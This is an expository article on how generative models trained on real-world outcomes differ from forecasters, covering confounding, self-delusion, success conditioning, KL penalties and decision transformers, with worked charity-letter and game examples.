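# Predicting Success versus Causing It: What Generative Models Learn When Trained on Real-World Outcomes

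## Two questions about a successful action

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other outputs by drawing them from a probability distribution. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the best-known kind. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a large existing collection. Many then train it further on the results of its own outputs, such as whether a program it wrote runs, a user clicks or a reader gives money.

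The further training changes which question the outputs answer. Someone who has studied a record of fund-raising appeals can forecast what a successful appeal usually looks like. Someone who has to write the next appeal is choosing an intervention, a deliberate change to the world made for its effect, and needs to know which letter would bring in the money. The two answers often agree, but they can differ because something other than the letter helped cause the recorded successes. They can also differ because a forecast spreads its probability over everything successful charities do, while a charity that only wants the money should send the best letter every time.

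### Forecasting from a record

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every possible text has some probability, usually a tiny one, and the model generates text by sampling from this distribution. The base distribution is the model's distribution before any training on outcomes.

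Forecasters work by conditioning, which means keeping only the cases in which some statement is true and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The probability of A given B is written P(A | B). Conditioning a record on success gives the observational conditional, P(action | success), which is the distribution of actions among the recorded cases that succeeded. A forecaster who knows only that an appeal in the record succeeded should use this distribution to predict its letter.

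### Seeing and doing

A record shows what happened when people chose actions for their own reasons. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses ice cream to explain why this is a problem. Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because both increase in hot weather. Conditioning on low sales picks out cold days, when crime is also lower. Closing every ice cream shop would also lower sales, but it wouldn't change the weather or the crime rate.

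Judea Pearl's do-operator marks this difference. P(success | short letter) is the success rate among charities that happened to send a short letter. P(success | do(short letter)) is the rate that would follow if somebody made all charities send one, whatever they would have sent otherwise. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) describes the operation as a minimally invasive intervention that sets one variable and leaves all other relationships unaltered. In a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, the operation deletes only the arrows that point into the chosen variable.

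For a generative model, what matters is the interventional success rate, P(success | do(output)), which is the chance of success when the model itself produces the output. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that a model's own outputs always count as interventions. The people in the record may have acted on knowledge that the model lacks, so when the model chooses the same action, its choice is not evidence that the circumstances are the same.

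A confounder is a hidden or unrecorded cause that influences both the choice of action and its success. Once somebody does record it, a calculation called back-door adjustment can recover the effect of acting from data that nobody gathered by experiment:

P(success | do(action)) = Σ P(success | action, z) × P(z), summed over the values z of the confounder.

The formula averages the action's success rates at each value of the confounder, weighting each rate by that value's share of the whole population. The error in plain conditioning comes from weighting each rate by the value's share among those who took the action.

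Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply the formula to textbook figures for 700 patients, some of whom took a drug. The recovery rate was 78% among patients who took the drug and 83% among those who didn't, so the drug looks harmful. Yet among men the recovery rate was 93% with the drug and 87% without it, and among women it was 73% with the drug and 69% without it. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises here because women took the drug about three times as often as men and recovered less often with or without it. Weighting the rates for men and women by their numbers in the whole group, 357 and 343, gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if no one does.

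Only some recorded variables belong in the sum, and the back-door criterion tests whether a set of them is suitable. The set must contain no effect of the action. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, for example, comparing only patients who ended with the same blood pressure would hide part of the drug's effect. The set must also block every path in the causal graph that connects the action and the outcome and starts with an arrow into the action. Such a back-door path can make the action and the outcome move together even if neither affects the other.

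An experimenter who assigns the action by lot can skip all this, because nothing then influences both the choice and the outcome.

### An invented example: short and long letters

Suppose half of all charities are well known and half are unknown. The well-known ones send a short appeal letter 90% of the time and the unknown ones 10% of the time. All other letters are long. A letter succeeds if it brings in a gift, and the chances of success are as follows.

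| | Short letter | Long letter |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known charity | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Unknown charity | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Long letters have a success rate 0.1 higher than short ones for both kinds of charity. But suppose the record lists only the length of each letter and whether it succeeded. Out of 1,000 charities, the well-known ones send 450 short letters, of which 270 succeed, and the unknown ones send 50, of which 5 succeed. Short letters therefore succeed 275 times out of 500, a rate of 0.55. Long letters succeed 35 times for well-known charities and 90 times for unknown ones, which is 125 times out of 500, a rate of 0.25. Short letters appear to work more than twice as well because most short letters come from charities that donors already know.

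Back-door adjustment for fame, the confounder, gives the opposite ranking. Half of the charities are famous, so sending a short letter succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and sending a long one with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45.

The reversal can be more drastic. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2024) describes an imaginary clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of their patients and another to everyone else. Only fairly young patients ever recover, so the treatment for the old has a recorded recovery rate of zero. Yet it is the better treatment, and 40% of patients would recover if everyone received it.

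### Training on outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score is a measured real-world result, such as whether a gift arrives. Bareinboim and colleagues classify ordinary learning from data as "seeing" and reinforcement learning as "doing".

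If a model writes appeals for charities without any information about how well known they are, its choice between short and long appeals cannot depend on fame, so its trials amount to a randomised experiment. The success rates in those trials are the interventional ones, 0.35 and 0.45, so no adjustment is needed. However, Pearl points out that reinforcement learning reveals only the consequences of actions the learner tried in training. Predicting the effect of an untried action requires a causal model.

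The model's own trials also have an advantage over an adjusted record, because their results include any side effects of the intervention itself. The adjustment formula assumes there are none. If donors can tell that a machine wrote the letter, and dislike that, then a long letter from the model is not the same action as a long letter in the record.

The trials cannot correct a badly chosen measure. A charity may want donors who stay for years but score each letter by first-month gifts, and a pushy letter might raise those gifts while driving donors away. The proxy gap is the difference between the outcome measured and the outcome wanted. It differs from an error about causes, because training could estimate every letter's effect on first-month gifts perfectly and still lead to a letter the charity would regret.

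Once training has the right success rates, how far does it move the model? A mild form of training is to run the model, keep its successful runs and train it to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that this method is now a core component of how developers refine language models after their initial training. When the model produces a single output, the resulting success-conditioned policy gives each possible output a probability proportional to its base probability times its interventional success rate. The extreme form produces the success maximiser, a policy that always chooses the output with the highest interventional success rate.

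Suppose the model's base distribution is 50/50, the same as the overall split between short and long letters in the record. Success conditioning gives weights of 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 for short letters and 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 for long ones. Dividing both by their sum, 0.4, gives 44% and 56%. The observational conditional is the split among the 400 successes in the record, of which 275, or 69%, were short letters. The last column below gives the success rate of a model that sends letters in each of these proportions without knowing who the charity is.

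| | Short | Long | Success rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 50% | 50% | 0.400 |
| Observational conditional | 69% | 31% | 0.381 |
| Success-conditioned policy | 44% | 56% | 0.406 |
| Success maximiser | 0% | 100% | 0.450 |

A model that copied the letters of successful charities would do worse than one that tossed a coin.

The table shows two gaps. The drop from 69% to 44% short letters is a confounding gap, between the record and the effect of acting. Both figures start from an even split and keep only successes, but the 69% comes from the charities' successes and the 44% from the model's own. The drop from 44% to none is a selection gap, between mild and strong selection. The success-conditioned policy and the success maximiser use the same correct success rates, and differ only in how strongly they favour the letters with the higher rate.

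### The selection gap

One round of imitating success can improve the success rate very little. Russo gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Starting from an even split, one round raises the better option's share from 50% to 50.5%, which closes 1% of the gap to the best possible success rate. In the letters example, one round closes an eighth of that gap.

The effect compounds over repeated rounds, though. Each round multiplies the odds of a long letter against a short one by 0.45/0.35, so long letters make up about 78% after five rounds, 93% after ten and more than 99% after twenty. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) proved that in a broad class of decision problems, including problems with many steps, the policy's results approach the best achievable using only actions to which the starting policy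 gave some probability. An output with a base probability of zero stays at zero however well it would work. A rare but better letter would need more rounds to take over because it starts from a smaller share.

Reinforcement learning can reach the extreme without any such series of rounds because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, expected reward is highest when the model puts all probability on the single best output, or on several if they tie. They object that this treats the model only as a policy for choosing the best action, when a generative model is supposed to capture a varied distribution. In practice, researchers have found that training to maximise reward made models less fluent and more repetitive in tasks from translation to dialogue.

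The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a training cost for moving away from the base distribution. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained distribution, base distribution).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares each output's probability under the trained model with its probability under the base model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of trained to base probability, averaged over the outputs that the trained model produces, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the penalty as a deduction for making unlikely responses likelier. The weight β scales the deduction.

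In the letters example, moving from an even split to only long letters produces a divergence of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and raises the success rate by 0.05. If β is 0.1, the penalty for this move is 0.069, which is more than the gain. The best compromise is then to send long letters about 73% of the time. If β is 0.02, the best compromise is to send them more than 99% of the time. Selection strength means how far training pushes probability towards outputs with better results, whether through a smaller β or more rounds of selection. Developers set it in different ways. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a lecture on refining language models, notes that best practice for restraints like the divergence penalty is different when a program can verify the answers.

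### The confounding gap

How large the confounding gap is depends on what information the model has. Suppose now that every request states whether the charity is well known, and that the record does too. Among well-known charities, short letters succeeded 60% of the time in the record, and they would succeed 60% of the time if the model sent them, because nothing else in the example influences both the letter and the gift. In symbols,

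P(success | letter, kind of charity) = P(success | do(letter), kind of charity).

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the same point with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every opened box in the record contains the prize. A model without this information that conditions on its own pick as if the expert had made it will predict a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. If the model is given the prize's location, conditioning and intervening produce the same prediction.

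When the charity's fame is known, the forecast and the success-conditioned policy also agree, provided that both start from the same share of short letters. Well-known charities send short letters 90% of the time, and short letters make up 0.54/0.61, or 89%, of their successes. A model that starts with the same 90% share and is trained on its own successes when writing for well-known charities also arrives at 89%. For unknown charities, the forecast and the policy both give 5%. A model that started from an even split would instead arrive at 46% for well-known charities and 33% for unknown ones, but only because of its different starting point, not because of a mistake about causes.

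None of this affects the selection gap. The long letter works better for both kinds of charity, so the success maximiser always sends it. But a forecaster who learns that a well-known charity's appeal succeeded should still predict that the letter was short.

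## Hidden causes behind successful actions

A developer can turn a forecaster into an actor by letting it do whatever it predicts an expert would do next. Even a perfect forecaster can fail in this role, because it may treat its own choices as if they were based on an expert's knowledge.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion and illustrate it with a game in which one box holds a prize and the other holds a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The model learns from a long record of which box an informed expert opened and what was inside.

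The model makes no mistakes when forecasting the expert's results. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 of holding the prize. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there, because the expert would otherwise have opened box 2. It therefore predicts P(prize | a) = 1, where a is the choice of box.

Now the model plays without the expert. It predicts that the expert would choose each box with probability 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this pick as it treated the expert's, it infers that the prize is in box 1 and predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain of a prize if it had picked box 2. The true probability of a prize is P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2.

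Bayes' rule shows where the mistake enters. Let θ be the location of the prize and o the contents of the opened box, and read ∝ as "is proportional to". Someone who watches the expert should use

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Someone who chose the box without knowing θ should use

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The missing factor, P(a | θ), is the evidence about θ that an informed choice provides. A model's own outputs therefore count as interventions, while data from outside count as ordinary evidence. The model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from having chosen them. This rule depends on the causal order. If somebody placed the prize in whichever box the player chose, the player would be right to feel certain that the chosen box contained it.

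In longer games the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulate a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third (0.25/0.75). But a model that counts its own pull as an expert's also multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so they double and the model becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, a model that made this mistake got stuck on a wrong arm twice. A model that treated its pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run.

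### Choosing a goal is also an action

A common way to get useful behaviour from a predictive model is to label each recorded game with its final result, then ask the model for the moves of a game that ended well. The model then samples from P(action | goal). Ortega and colleagues argue that this repeats the error of treating an action as an observation, because the user chooses the goal rather than observing that it was reached.

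In the fund-raising example, well-known charities are half of all charities but sent 305 of the 400 successful letters. Conditioning on success therefore raises the probability that the charity is well known from 50% to 76%, and the share of short letters rises with it to 69%. Setting success as the target cannot make the client well known, so the model writes letters suited to a well-known charity even though the client probably isn't one.

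### When copying is safe

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce an expert's choices, and causal imitation learning studies when this also reproduces the expert's results. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film motorway traffic from above. The footage shows each car's speed and position but not its tail light, which the driver behind reacts to. In the paper's numerical version, the right acceleration depends on the light, which is equally likely to be on or off regardless of what the drone can see. The driver always chooses correctly and gets a reward of 1. A system that chooses each acceleration as often as the drivers do, but without seeing the light, gets 0.5 on average.

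Zhang and colleagues prove that copying matches the expert's results when the learner sees everything the expert's choice depended on. If the learner sees less and only the causal graph is known, imitation is possible exactly when some set of variables visible to the learner meets the back-door criterion, that is, blocks every back-door path between the action and the reward. A hidden influence on the expert doesn't hurt imitation if it affects the reward only through the action. For example, if tail lights influenced drivers but didn't affect which acceleration was best, the learner would do as well as the drivers without seeing them. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the analysis to sequences of decisions.

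The gap can also vanish when the model's observations reveal the hidden cause. A request that mentions a charity's television campaign makes it fairly clear that the charity is famous, even if the record has no "fame" field. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes how a learner can infer part of what the expert saw from earlier events in a recorded sequence. Noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees is a different problem, because it can distort the recorded link between situations and actions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, remove this distortion by using the history as an instrument, a variable that affects the action but has no connection with the noise.

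Even with no confounder left, luck and the model's own later choices can still mislead a model that plans several moves ahead.

### Retraining on the model's own play

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests whether experience cures self-delusion, using a game with a padlock. The padlock has 15 switches, which start in random positions and must match a secret code. The player flips one switch per turn. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five change at random. The experts in the training record know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 flips. The record includes the starting positions, the flips and the final success, but not the code. A small model can learn the ten fixed digits from these games, but it has no information about the other five when it plays a new game.

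The model learns from the record that an expert's flips are always right, so after flipping the last switches itself, it predicts that the lock will open. This delusion, measured as the KL divergence between the model's predicted probabilities of success and the correct ones, was 1.386 after training on expert games. A forecast that gave a 100% chance to an event with a true chance of 25% would have the same divergence.

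Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, labelled each game with its real result, and trained the model further on these games. The delusion measure fell to 0.177, but the share of games in which the model found the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play found the code 0.05% of the time.

So retraining corrected the model's predictions of its own results but did not reveal the correct settings of the five unknown switches. A player who flips each of these switches at most once tries at most six of their 32 possible settings, and so can open the lock in at most 19% of games. To do better, a player has to flip some of them more than once, which the experts never had any reason to do. Douglas and colleagues expect retraining to encourage wider searches, since the model has now been trained on its own failed attempts, but a gain of less than one percentage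 point is weak support for that.

According to their proof, the forecast improved because the model chose its flips without access to the hidden digits. Its own games therefore amounted to a randomised experiment and showed the true effects of its actions. This works only if the hidden facts vary independently of the model's choice, the model actually acts, and somebody records what happens.

Language models' output often ends up on the web and in later training data. Ortega and colleagues warn that relearning from such text only confirms a model's delusions. For example, training on a thousand games would not correct these delusions if the model itself had written that a lock opened in each game.

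Ortega and colleagues propose a different remedy, called counterfactual teaching. The model acts and the game continues from its action, while an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what they would have done. Training then raises the probability the model gives to the expert's choice. This teaches the model to imitate the expert while treating its own past actions as interventions, but it requires an expert to be available throughout training, whereas training on outcomes needs only the results.

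### Whether more records would help

Ortega and colleagues argue that recorded expert games cannot replace a live expert, even if the records contain every possible sequence of events. Once the model makes a move that the recorded expert didn't make, the record of that game no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to another recorded game that began with the model's move doesn't help, because the expert in that game may have made the move for a reason that doesn't apply in this one.

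*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained only on records of another player's actions can still learn how to experiment. The simplest game in the study has five variables, and the causal links between them change every round. The player gets five turns to set variables and watch what changes, and must then make one named variable as large as possible. The recorded expert sets each variable in turn, works out the links and makes the best move. A neural network that learned only to copy these moves earned close to the best possible reward in new games.

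In the training games, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test games, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network found and used this influence, so it had not simply memorised the links from training. Its moves were closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules based on correlations. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations that had not appeared in training.

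Lampinen and colleagues obtained a similar result with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In each task, the model had to experiment to determine whether colour, shape or texture earned the reward. After four worked examples in which only two of these properties were ever the answer, the model could identify the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Explanations also helped when the data alone could not show which property mattered. In one experiment, the rewarded object stood out in colour, shape and texture at once. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when each property singled out a different object.

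These results are compatible with the argument about expert records, because the two experts start with different knowledge. Lampinen's expert starts each round of the five-variable game knowing no more than the learner, and the learner can see how it discovers the links, so its final move doesn't depend on hidden knowledge. The expert with the two boxes never has to experiment, so even a million more of those games would contain no experiments to copy. Similarly, the padlock model could learn how to search for a combination from records of burglars trying them, but not from records of owners opening their own locks.

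More passive data can help if it shows people finding things out and if the model can run its own experiments when it is used. In follow-up tests, merely watching the variables in a new game was not enough. The causal systems were also small. Lampinen and colleagues still regard confounding as a challenge for passive learners, and expect models with active training to develop more robust strategies.

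### Language models and their own earlier text

Douglas and colleagues describe how self-delusion could occur in a chatbot. When asked about a research paper, the model guesses that the author is "Maxwell". It then continues as though Maxwell were the author, because people who name an author in the training text usually know who it is.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then answered again, sometimes after advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer and 13.1% when they showed it. The first answer came from the model's own knowledge, so seeing it again added no information about the city. Yet without advice, the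 model's confidence in its first answer was too high by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when that answer was visible, and almost exactly right when it was hidden.

Simple copying does not explain the result. When the researchers replaced the model's answer with the wrong one in an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the model switched 74.5% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence that produced it, which is very close to self-delusion. But the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. If the model were treating its own answer as an informed stranger's, this label should have made little difference. The researchers think a tendency towards self-consistency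 is more likely.

Earlier text can also be evidence about its author. Someone who has made several mistakes in a sum is more likely to make another, so a model that predicts text well should also be more likely to continue with a mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had models keep a running total and inserted wrong totals into their past answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, even though the researchers scored only the new addition and not the inherited total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect too. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues found that failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10–20% across 11 models, and that telling the models the attempts had failed did not fully remove the effect.

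Models often have the knowledge to correct their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often left errors uncorrected in their own output that they could correct in text from an outside source. This "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Inserted text can also mislead a model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added a sentence to a model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95.

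The effect is far from universal. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupted one step in a correct chain of reasoning and let the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45.3% of cases, corrected the error in 26.9%, and carried it through to the answer in 27.8%. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models that reason before each answer were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce successful outputs rather than likely continuations. But the models also never referred back to their earlier answers, which could also explain the result, since deleting the history helped ordinary models too. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

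To follow the rule about interventions, a model must at least distinguish its own output from other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models can do this after being trained as assistants. These models' next-word predictions were much less spread out on their own text than on another model's, while a base model showed no such difference. In one family of models, the ability appeared after training on example answers, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it. However, a model that recognises its own text may still treat it as evidence, and the narrower predictions show only that the models continue their own text with more confidence.

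The finding also complicates the experiments with planted errors, since a model may respond to planted text differently than to its own. Kumaran's main experiment avoids this problem by showing the model its real answer. The difference between planted and genuine errors also matters for training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial mistakes and found little improvement on the models' own mistakes. Even when a model flagged its own error, it often repeated it. They think this partly explains why reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs has been unusually good at teaching self-correction.

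## Luck and later choices in sequences chosen for success

A record can contain everything the players knew and still mislead a model that imitates their successes. Some players succeeded only because they were lucky. Others made a good opening move and then played badly, which makes the move look worse than it is. Researchers have studied both problems mainly with decision transformers.

A decision transformer is a neural network, similar to a language model, that learns to predict actions from recorded runs of a task labelled with their results. The label is the run's return, which is its total reward. The user enters a desired return, and the system carries out the actions that the network predicts, lowering the target as rewards arrive. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with methods that estimate the value of each action. With unlimited data, a decision transformer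 chooses actions according to Bayes' rule:

P(action | situation, return) = P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action) / P(return | situation).

This is the observational conditional, with the desired return in place of success.

### A gamble that paid off

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem of luck with a one-move game. The recorded players chose each of its three actions a third of the time. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time but loses an average of 6 otherwise, so its average return is −2.5. The other gamble never gives exactly 1.

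Suppose the record holds 600 games and a user asks for a return of 1. All 200 players who took the safe action earned 1, and so did 100 of the 200 who took the first gamble. A third of the games with a return of 1 were therefore gambles, so the model gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17,

although the safe action would have paid 1 every time. In the games that the model imitates, the gamble always won. When the model plays, it wins only half the time. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

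This example has no confounder. The players knew nothing about how the gamble would turn out, so the recorded outcomes reflect the true odds of every action. But selecting games with a return of 1 discards the losses. The model earns exactly 1 in 83% of games, compared with 50% for the recorded players, so it would be an improvement if earning exactly 1 were all that mattered. Russo proved that exact conditioning on a yes-or-no success never lowers the success rate. Such conditioning can still lower the average return, as it does here, when the definition of success ignores how bad the failures are.

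### Goals that do not depend on luck

Paster and McIlraith's theorem with Ba identifies the goals that a return-conditioned model can reach every time. It assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit to the data and a goal that some recorded runs reached. The model can then reach the goal reliably exactly when, at every step,

P(next situation | history) = P(next situation | history, goal reached),

where the history includes the latest action. In other words, learning that a run reached its goal must reveal nothing new about how chance events turned out. A return of 1 in the gambling game fails this test, because it reveals that any gamble won. The goal of taking the safe action passes. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) gave a counterexample to an earlier version of the proof, which considered only the latest situation and action. The corrected theorem requires a model that remembers the whole run.

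Paster and colleagues use this result in a method called ESPER, short for "environment-stochasticity-independent representations". It replaces the goal of earning a certain return with the goal of behaving in a way that earns that return on average. There are three steps:

1. One network sorts the runs into clusters, and a second network tries to predict each next situation from the history and the cluster label. Training pushes the first network to make this prediction harder, so that the labels carry no information about luck. It also pushes the labels to be useful for predicting the players' actions, since otherwise a single cluster for all runs would do.
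2. The method calculates the average return of each cluster.
3. A decision transformer learns from the same runs, but with the cluster's average in place of each run's own return.

If the clusters in the gambling game correspond to the three actions, even a winning gamble gets the label −2.5. A model asked for a return of 1 then chooses only the safe action.

The researchers compared ESPER with an ordinary decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. The table shows each method's best average return. The highest possible average is 1 in every task.

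| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two figures for the decision transformer in Connect Four, 0.8 in its table and at most 0.2 in its text. The lower figure is more plausible because it matches the 60% win rate also given in the text, and because a version with a simpler network scored 0.24.

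In this version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the training games came from a nearly perfect player and half from a player who only stacked pieces on the right. The recorded wins therefore include both good play and stacks that the opponent happened not to block.

2048 is a sliding puzzle in which a new tile appears at a random place after every move. The player received a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The decision transformer did no better when trained on all 5 million recorded steps than when trained on 5% of them. Since the return is either a win or a loss, Russo's result suggests that conditioning on a win improved too little on the recorded play, rather than making it worse.

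ESPER needs a reasonably good predictor of the environment, and its results can vary with the settings of its first step. In tasks without chance events, it reduces to ordinary return conditioning, and the two performed similarly overall in tests on simulated robots. *Dichotomy of Control* proposes a related method that also did better than return conditioning when chance had a large effect.

### Conditioning the environment by mistake

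The same problem appears in control as inference, a framework that treats the choice of actions as a problem of conditioning. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, meaning that the step was "optimal". It is true with probability exp(reward), where all rewards are zero or negative. If the actions have equal probabilities to begin with, conditioning on every step being optimal gives

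P(run | optimal) ∝ P(run) × exp(total reward).

Conditioning on success works well if each action has a fixed result. If chance matters, conditioning changes both the probabilities of the actions and the probabilities of what the environment does after each action. The second change is a mistake, because the agent controls only its actions. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes it as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

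For example, suppose a gamble costs nothing with probability 0.1 and costs 10 with probability 0.9, while a safe action always costs 3. The gamble's average reward is −9. Exact conditioning instead gives it the value

log(0.1 × e⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰) = −2.3,

which is better than −3. The resulting policy gambles 67% of the time. Among gambles that count as optimal, the lucky result has a probability of 99.96%, although its real probability is 10%.

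The gamble is more likely to count as optimal, with a probability of 10% against 5% for the safe action, because exp(reward) is so small for costs of both 3 and 10 that the difference between them hardly matters. So the policy fits this artificial definition of success but doesn't maximize average reward.

Levine corrects the problem with variational inference, which approximates a distribution with the closest match from a restricted set. Here the set contains the distributions over runs in which the environment behaves as it really does, so only the policy can change. The best match maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across actions. In the example, the gamble now has its true value of −9, and the policy chooses it about 0.25% of the time. This objective is the KL-penalised one that Korbak and colleagues discuss, with β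 = 1 and a base distribution that gives every action the same probability.

*Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that the exact calculation resembles the equation for deliberately risk-seeking control, and that the exact and variational policies agree when the system is deterministic. Reinforcement learning on a model's own trials doesn't need this correction, because it uses the failed trials as well as the successful ones.

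### Openings that other players wasted

Later choices can mislead a model even if it predicts every chance event with the correct odds. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. The best opening is a diamond if the player follows it with two more.

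Suppose the recorded players chose at random. Out of 800 games, 400 began with a diamond, and in 100 of these the player chose two more diamonds and won. The other 400 began with a heart, and players won 200 of them. So 100 of the 300 wins began with a diamond, and P(diamond first | win) = 1/3.

A model conditioned on winning opens with a diamond a third of the time. When it does, it always plays the other two diamonds, because every recorded winner who opened with a diamond did so. It wins all of these games and half of the rest, or 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games. The recorded players won only 3/8 of theirs, but a player who always chose diamonds would win every game.

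Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its opening as if a typical recorded player would make the remaining moves, although the model will make them itself, and better. An opening's interventional success rate depends on who plays the rest of the game. For a diamond, the rate is 1/4 if a random player continues and 1 if the model does.

The problem can be worse when the record mixes a few skilled decision-makers with many unskilled ones. Suppose a charity can begin with a letter that asks for nothing, and this works very well if a second letter asks for a gift. If most charities in the record never sent the second letter, the first will look useless. A model that imitates successful charities will then rarely send the first letter, even if it would have followed up with the second.

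In the card game, incoherence is the selection gap measured one step at a time. If each game counts as a single output of three cards, three diamonds have a base probability of 1/8 and a success rate of 1. The overall win rate is 3/8, so conditioning on success again gives three diamonds a probability of (1/8 × 1) / (3/8) = 1/3. The success maximiser would choose them every time. Douglas and colleagues define a policy's incoherence as the KL divergence between its choices after and before conditioning on success, summed over all situations. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own successes reduces incoherence to zero in the limit.

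They also trained a decision transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and tested it against an opponent that moved at random. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. When the model moved first, its average score was 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on winning. Retraining on its own games raised the conditioned score to 0.82, and a second round raised it to 0.83. However, the measured divergence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after the first round, then rose to 4.63 after the second. This doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts a fall only in the limit, but it makes it unclear how much of the improvement in score came from reduced incoherence.

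A good early move never appears in a successful run if the recorded players always followed it with a mistake. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two groups of runs. Runs in the first group start at A and earn nothing. Half of them go to B, but then take a wrong turn. Runs in the second group start elsewhere, pass through B, take the right turn and earn 1. Together, the records show how to get from A to the reward. But because no run from A earned 1, conditioning on a return of 1 there is undefined, and conditioning on 0 leads to B only half the time. A method that estimates values would learn that B is a good place to be and go there from A.

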